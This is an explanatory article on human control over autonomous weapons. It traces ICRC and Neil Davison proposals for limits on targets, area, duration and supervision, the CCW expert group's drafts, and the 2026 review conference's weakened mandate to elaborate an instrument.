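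Control over the environment is harder. At sea or in the air, armed forces can declare an exclusion zone and warn ships and aircraft by radio. On land they can put up barriers and signs, but the enemy may control the road, and any warning to civilians would also alert the tank crews. Boulanin and colleagues note that fences and signs around minefields did not protect civilians well enough. Near a town, the commander may have to watch the road from the air and call off the search when families start to leave by car.

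Control requires supervision, which people are bad at. The report says operators trust a reliable system too much and stop checking it, or ignore one that has given false alarms. They also struggle to take over suddenly in an emergency, which contributed to two incidents in 2003 in which American Patriot air defence systems fired on friendly forces. The commander in charge described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

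One remedy is to have more supervisors. The report cites a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to oversee robots safely:

*N*ₕ = *N*ᵥ + *N*ₚ + 1

Here *N*ₕ is the number of people, *N*ᵥ the number of vehicles and *N*ₚ the number of payloads they carry, and the extra person is a safety officer. One drone with one payload would need three people, and ten such drones would need 21. This conflicts with the aim of any army that wants autonomy so that a single operator can run a whole swarm.

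The enemy can also jam the radio link, which would prevent the supervisors from monitoring the drone or intervening. The commander could have the drone abort whenever it loses contact, but then it would be little use against an enemy with good jammers, and the ability to work without a link is one of the main military attractions of autonomy. Boulanin and colleagues recommend planning for jamming by tightening the other limits, such as the choice of targets and the fail-safe mechanism. This may be adequate for a drone that hunts warships in an empty sea, but near the town nobody would be able to react when the families drive out.

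| Limit on the drone | What designers or a treaty could fix in advance | What depends on the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Military vehicles such as tanks, never people | Whether other vehicles nearby could match the profile |
| Area | The drone must have a boundary it cannot cross | Where the boundary runs |
| Duration | The drone must have a timer | How many minutes are safe |
| Deactivation | A remote off switch and an automatic one | Whether the radio link will hold |
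| Civilians | No use in populated areas | Who is on the road that afternoon |
| Supervision | A live picture and a veto for the operator | How many operators, and how long they have to react |
| Predictable functioning | Testing, and software that users can understand | Whether conditions resemble those of the tests |

Davison concedes much of the right-hand column. He told SafeGround that it is hard to be definitive about duration and area, which "may be quite context dependent". His rule of thumb is that a more complex environment calls for a shorter time and a smaller area. A twenty-minute limit, for example, might be needlessly strict in a desert but far too long in a suburb.

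This concession weakens the scheme, because the Swiss complaint about empty adjectives applies again if a treaty requires only that time and area be suitably limited. But the scheme still improves on "meaningful human control" because investigators would know what to ask. After a bad strike, the commander would have to say where the boundary was, when the timer was due to run out and who was watching the screen.

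### How the phrase fared in the 2026 draft

By the end of 2025 the negotiators had combined the rival words into "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in their working draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025). According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the drafters moved this phrase from the part of the text about existing humanitarian law to the part about obligations specific to these weapons. The move made the phrase look more like a new duty, which is harder for states that think existing law is sufficient to accept.

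Campaigners no longer cared much whether human control was called "meaningful". In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) treated "meaningful human control" and the draft's phrase as alternatives, and gave the substance more importance than the term. It criticised the draft for requiring control without clearly prohibiting weapons that inherently lack it.

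The July version kept "human judgement and control" in paragraph 36, followed by four sub-paragraphs on how to put it into practice. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states not to lose that detail. The wording remained contentious until the last days of the session. The transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that on 3 September the chair moved the paragraphs on the human role from the formal discussion to an informal meeting that evening.

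The final report kept both control and judgment as requirements for complying with humanitarian law. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record its understanding that these references set no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control". Davison's scheme does not require constant direct control either, since it counts a timer and a boundary as controls.

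The deletions affect his case more. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped references to ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. An army would still have to use the drone near the town lawfully, but the text no longer mentions any need for operators to be able to predict or explain what the software does.

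## Why did the ICRC ask for new law in 2021, and what have states done about it?

From 2015 the ICRC asked governments to agree limits on autonomous weapons without insisting that the limits be legally binding. Davison still held this position in March 2021, when he told SafeGround that the ICRC wanted "internationally agreed limits", which could mean a treaty, a political declaration or military guidelines. He reported that most states in the UN talks wanted legally binding rules, but the ICRC had not yet called for such rules.

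The ICRC called for new law two months later, when Peter Maurer, then its president, announced in a speech to diplomats, *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, that the limits should take "the form of new legally binding rules". He said new rules would clarify how existing law constrains these weapons and add to it where necessary, for example to deal with ethical concerns. He thought the matter urgent because armed forces were becoming interested in weapons that could attack more kinds of target over larger areas, including in cities. He still saw a use for declarations and good-practice guidance alongside a treaty.

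Much of what the ICRC recommended in 2021 had appeared in Davison's earlier work. In 2018 he wrote that preserving human agency might rule out autonomous weapons that target people, which the ICRC now recommended banning. The report he co-wrote in 2020 had already proposed limits on targets, area and duration.

### What the ICRC recommended

The ICRC's position paper has three parts:

1. Ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those designed or used in such a way that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects.
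2. Ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons, meaning those designed or used to apply force to people.
3. Restrict all other autonomous weapons through a combination of limits:
   - on targets, for example only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and incoming missiles
   - on how long the weapon operates, over what area and on what scale
   - on the situations in which armies use it, for example only where there are no civilians
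   - on how people supervise it, so that they can step in and switch it off in time

The reason for the ban on unpredictable weapons is mainly legal: the ICRC thinks they are likely to be indiscriminate.

The anti-personnel ban rests partly on the ethical objection to letting sensors and software decide who dies, and partly on the law that protects soldiers who can no longer fight. Maurer asked who would spare the wounded if nobody was there to recognise that they were out of action. In August 2026 the ICRC added that such weapons might spread beyond war. Police forces could adopt them, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Criminals or armed groups could also acquire or modify them.

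One of Maurer's examples shows why the ICRC wants several restrictions at once. He imagined a weapon that mistakes civilian buses for army transports of a similar shape and strikes every bus over a wide area, while its user cannot stop it. A rule that the weapon may attack only tanks and missiles should prevent it from attacking buses. If it did so anyway, confining it to a smaller area would put fewer buses at risk, and a supervisor with an off switch could stop it after the first strike.

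### Where does the ban on unpredictable weapons begin?

Davison says the consequences of using any autonomous weapon are "always unpredictable to a degree". Taken literally, a ban on unpredictable weapons would therefore include the missile defences that he and the ICRC are willing to accept. The position paper avoids this with the word "sufficiently", but does not say how much predictability is sufficient. Davison's later question-and-answer article is more concrete, saying the ban might cover weapons controlled by machine learning in general.

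These two tests can give opposite answers. Suppose a warship's missile defence system uses machine learning to distinguish missiles from seabirds. No engineer can explain every classification, but if the gun fires only at fast objects approaching over empty sea, its effects are easy to foresee. A ban on machine learning would still prohibit it. The ban would not cover a simple heat-seeking weapon that an army releases over a town for a whole day, even though its user has very little idea what it will hit.

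The test based on effects is better at identifying danger, but the test based on technology is easier to apply. A government lawyer can find out whether engineers trained a weapon's software on data. The lawyer can only give an opinion on whether its effects are "sufficiently" predictable, and works for the government that wants the weapon. A general ban on machine learning has also become much more ambitious since 2021, because both sides in the war in Ukraine now fly many drones with machine vision.

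In paragraph 32 of their July 2026 draft, the negotiators based the ban on effects, prohibiting the use of autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. The threshold for the ban therefore comes from existing law. The drawback is that a government that already considers its weapon lawful will also conclude that the ban doesn't cover it.

### Can a treaty ban a feature?

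In the same article, Davison cites the treaties on landmines, blinding lasers and cluster munitions as precedents for new rules. Maurer cited an older precedent, the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 on exploding bullets, and pointed out that states have sometimes acted before a weapon was in wide use. But these treaties deal with types of weapon, whereas Davison treats autonomy as a feature that a weapon can have.

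The ICRC's proposal allows for this, since it covers how people design and use weapons. The older treaties also focus less on objects than they seem to. The 1997 landmine treaty defines an anti-personnel mine by what sets it off, "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The ICRC used almost the same words in August 2026 when it drafted a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers prohibits only those military lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Another CCW protocol restricts where armies may use incendiary weapons and forbids dropping them from aircraft on targets among concentrations of civilians.

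There are good precedents for writing such rules, but they are less helpful for checking that states obey them. Inspectors can count landmines and watch an army destroy them. To check a drone's software, governments would have to rely on developers' records, test results and investigations of suspicious strikes, all of which states at war are reluctant to share.

### The case that existing law is enough

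Opponents of a treaty say that humanitarian law already covers these weapons. At the CCW expert meeting in 2015, William Boothby, a former legal officer in Britain's Royal Air Force, and Eric Talbot Jensen, an American law professor and former army lawyer, said existing law was adequate if governments carried out proper weapons reviews. The British government agreed.

A weapons review is a legal check that a government makes before it adopts a new weapon. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires its member states to determine whether using the weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Reviewers can reject the weapon or approve it with conditions, such as use only at sea.

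The argument against a new treaty is a serious one. The rule against attacking civilians applies to every weapon, so a new technology does not by itself leave a gap in the law. Weapons reviewers can study a real weapon and its test results, while diplomats negotiating a treaty have to argue about hypothetical ones. A treaty could also outlaw a weapon that later turned out to harm fewer civilians than the alternatives.

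In June 2026 the ICRC said that existing law restricts autonomous weapons but "does not provide all the answers". It said new rules would also help manufacturers, who would know what was allowed before they built something and could avoid costly redesigns. In another statement, the ICRC said new rules would "clarify and specify" existing ones.

Much still needs clarifying. For example, reviewers in two countries could reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon because they disagree about whether a long patrol counts as one attack. Governments seldom publish their reviews, so outsiders would not know why the conclusions differed.

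The ICRC's case for new law is weaker for unpredictable weapons than for anti-personnel ones, because it already considers opaque machine-learning weapons probably illegal. If that is right, a ban would mostly restate existing law, though it would still bind governments that now read the law differently.

An anti-personnel ban would outlaw even weapons that a careful army could now use lawfully in some places. A weapons review cannot do this, because reviewers apply existing law. Opponents of the ban therefore have to show both that existing law protects civilians and that the ethical objection does not justify a new rule.

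### From the 2021 conference to a draft text

In his SafeGround interview, Davison called 2021 "crunch time" for agreeing on limits, with the CCW's sixth review conference due that December. Article 36 was blunter in *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*. It wanted the conference to move directly to negotiations and, if it did not, wanted states to start them independently.

The conference told the GGE to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking existing CCW protocols into account as examples (decision reproduced in UN, 2022), but it did not open negotiations.

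Davison then helped to build support inside the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, which includes the ICRC and the national societies. In February 2022 the ICRC and the Norwegian Red Cross held a workshop on whether the Movement should have a common position. In *Towards a Movement position on autonomous weapons*, Davison and Sverre wanted to update a 2013 resolution, which had only asked states to "fully consider the potential humanitarian impact" of these weapons. National societies were already talking to defence ministries and giving evidence to parliaments, and Davison and Sverre thought the societies would have more influence if they pooled their resources and all asked for the same thing. The paper reported broad support at the workshop and a sense of international "momentum" towards binding rules.

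In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric asked governments to conclude negotiations on a binding instrument by 2026, according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The following month, the members of the CCW gave the GGE the more specific task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in UN, 2025). The experts could draft what a treaty might contain, but could not assume that the instrument would be a treaty.

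The group's Dutch chair circulated a series of drafts from 2024, and support for them grew. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that in September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 countries took that position.

In August 2026 the ICRC also called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations, which it wanted to begin in 2027. But it said that leaving out two rules significantly undermined the text. One, which was still in the December 2025 version, would have limited autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. The other would have banned anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

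### Did the draft still ban anti-personnel weapons?

Paragraph 32 of the draft prohibited weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit. This could be read as banning many anti-personnel autonomous weapons, though the draft did not ban them by name. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using autonomous weapons against people would not pose a significant risk of violations. Anyone who accepts that assessment could conclude that hardly any of these weapons would satisfy paragraph 32.

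A government that wanted such weapons would read the paragraph differently. It might argue that an automatic gun guarding a fenced strip of border, where no civilian can go, has perfectly foreseeable effects. The ICRC would still worry that the gun might shoot an enemy soldier who climbs the fence to surrender. To avoid arguing over individual cases like this, the ICRC proposed a separate paragraph prohibiting these weapons "in all circumstances".

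The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the agreement a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Late changes to the text hurt the ICRC's case against unpredictable weapons. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) summarises a press investigation, based on anonymous sources, which found that American and Russian diplomats deleted the wording on predictability and reliability in the last 15 hours of talks. Weeks earlier, the ICRC had listed that wording among the parts that states must keep.

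### The November 2026 review conference

The seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of its main committees, had already proposed a treaty mandate under which states would negotiate a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that seven countries wanted to finish the draft in 2027. By midweek, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* had counted 98 governments in favour of binding rules.

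Fewer states opposed binding rules than supported them, but the opponents included big arms producers. The Reuters report *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* lists the United States, Russia and Israel among these producers (Farge, 2026). Under the consensus rule, any one of them could block a treaty.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. By Thursday evening, delegates had bracketed the main parts of the text as not agreed. One passage suggested that the new instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". This was close to what Boothby and Jensen had argued eleven years earlier. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised any kind of negotiation. Early on Saturday,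 Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were out of the text by 3:30 a.m.

| Date | Task | Status |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" | Adopted |
| November 2023 | Formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", its legal nature left open | Adopted |
| 23 October 2026 | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 | Proposed by Schialer |
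| 21 November 2026, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Rejected by Russia |
| 21 November 2026, at the close | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years | Adopted |

The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that the 128 member states had agreed to launch "the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years, and that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (AFP, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Switzerland's foreign ministry welcomed a mandate "to begin drafting an instrument" (release reproduced in Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument.

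The change of verb probably matters less than the attention it has received suggests. In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it produced a treaty five years later. But that committee's task was explicitly to write a convention, while the CCW mandate refers only to "an instrument", so one government could still insist on a non-binding document in 2028. The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" is also serious because those words described the structure the ICRC had recommended in 2021. Thöni still expects the work to separate weapons that the law can prohibit from those it can regulate, but the mandate does not require this.

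Davison's "crunch time" has therefore lasted more than five years. The ICRC was "confident that states will find a way to start negotiations", but they have not, unless the elaboration turns into negotiations under another name. Davison was right that most governments taking part in the talks favoured binding rules, and their number has since grown to about 100. That majority has not been enough inside the CCW, and Farge reports that some observers and former military officials now want states to consider a process outside it.

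The ICRC is still pursuing a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, the part of its proposal that fared worst. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on its law and policy blog on 3 December, calls for states to revisit the proposed ban.
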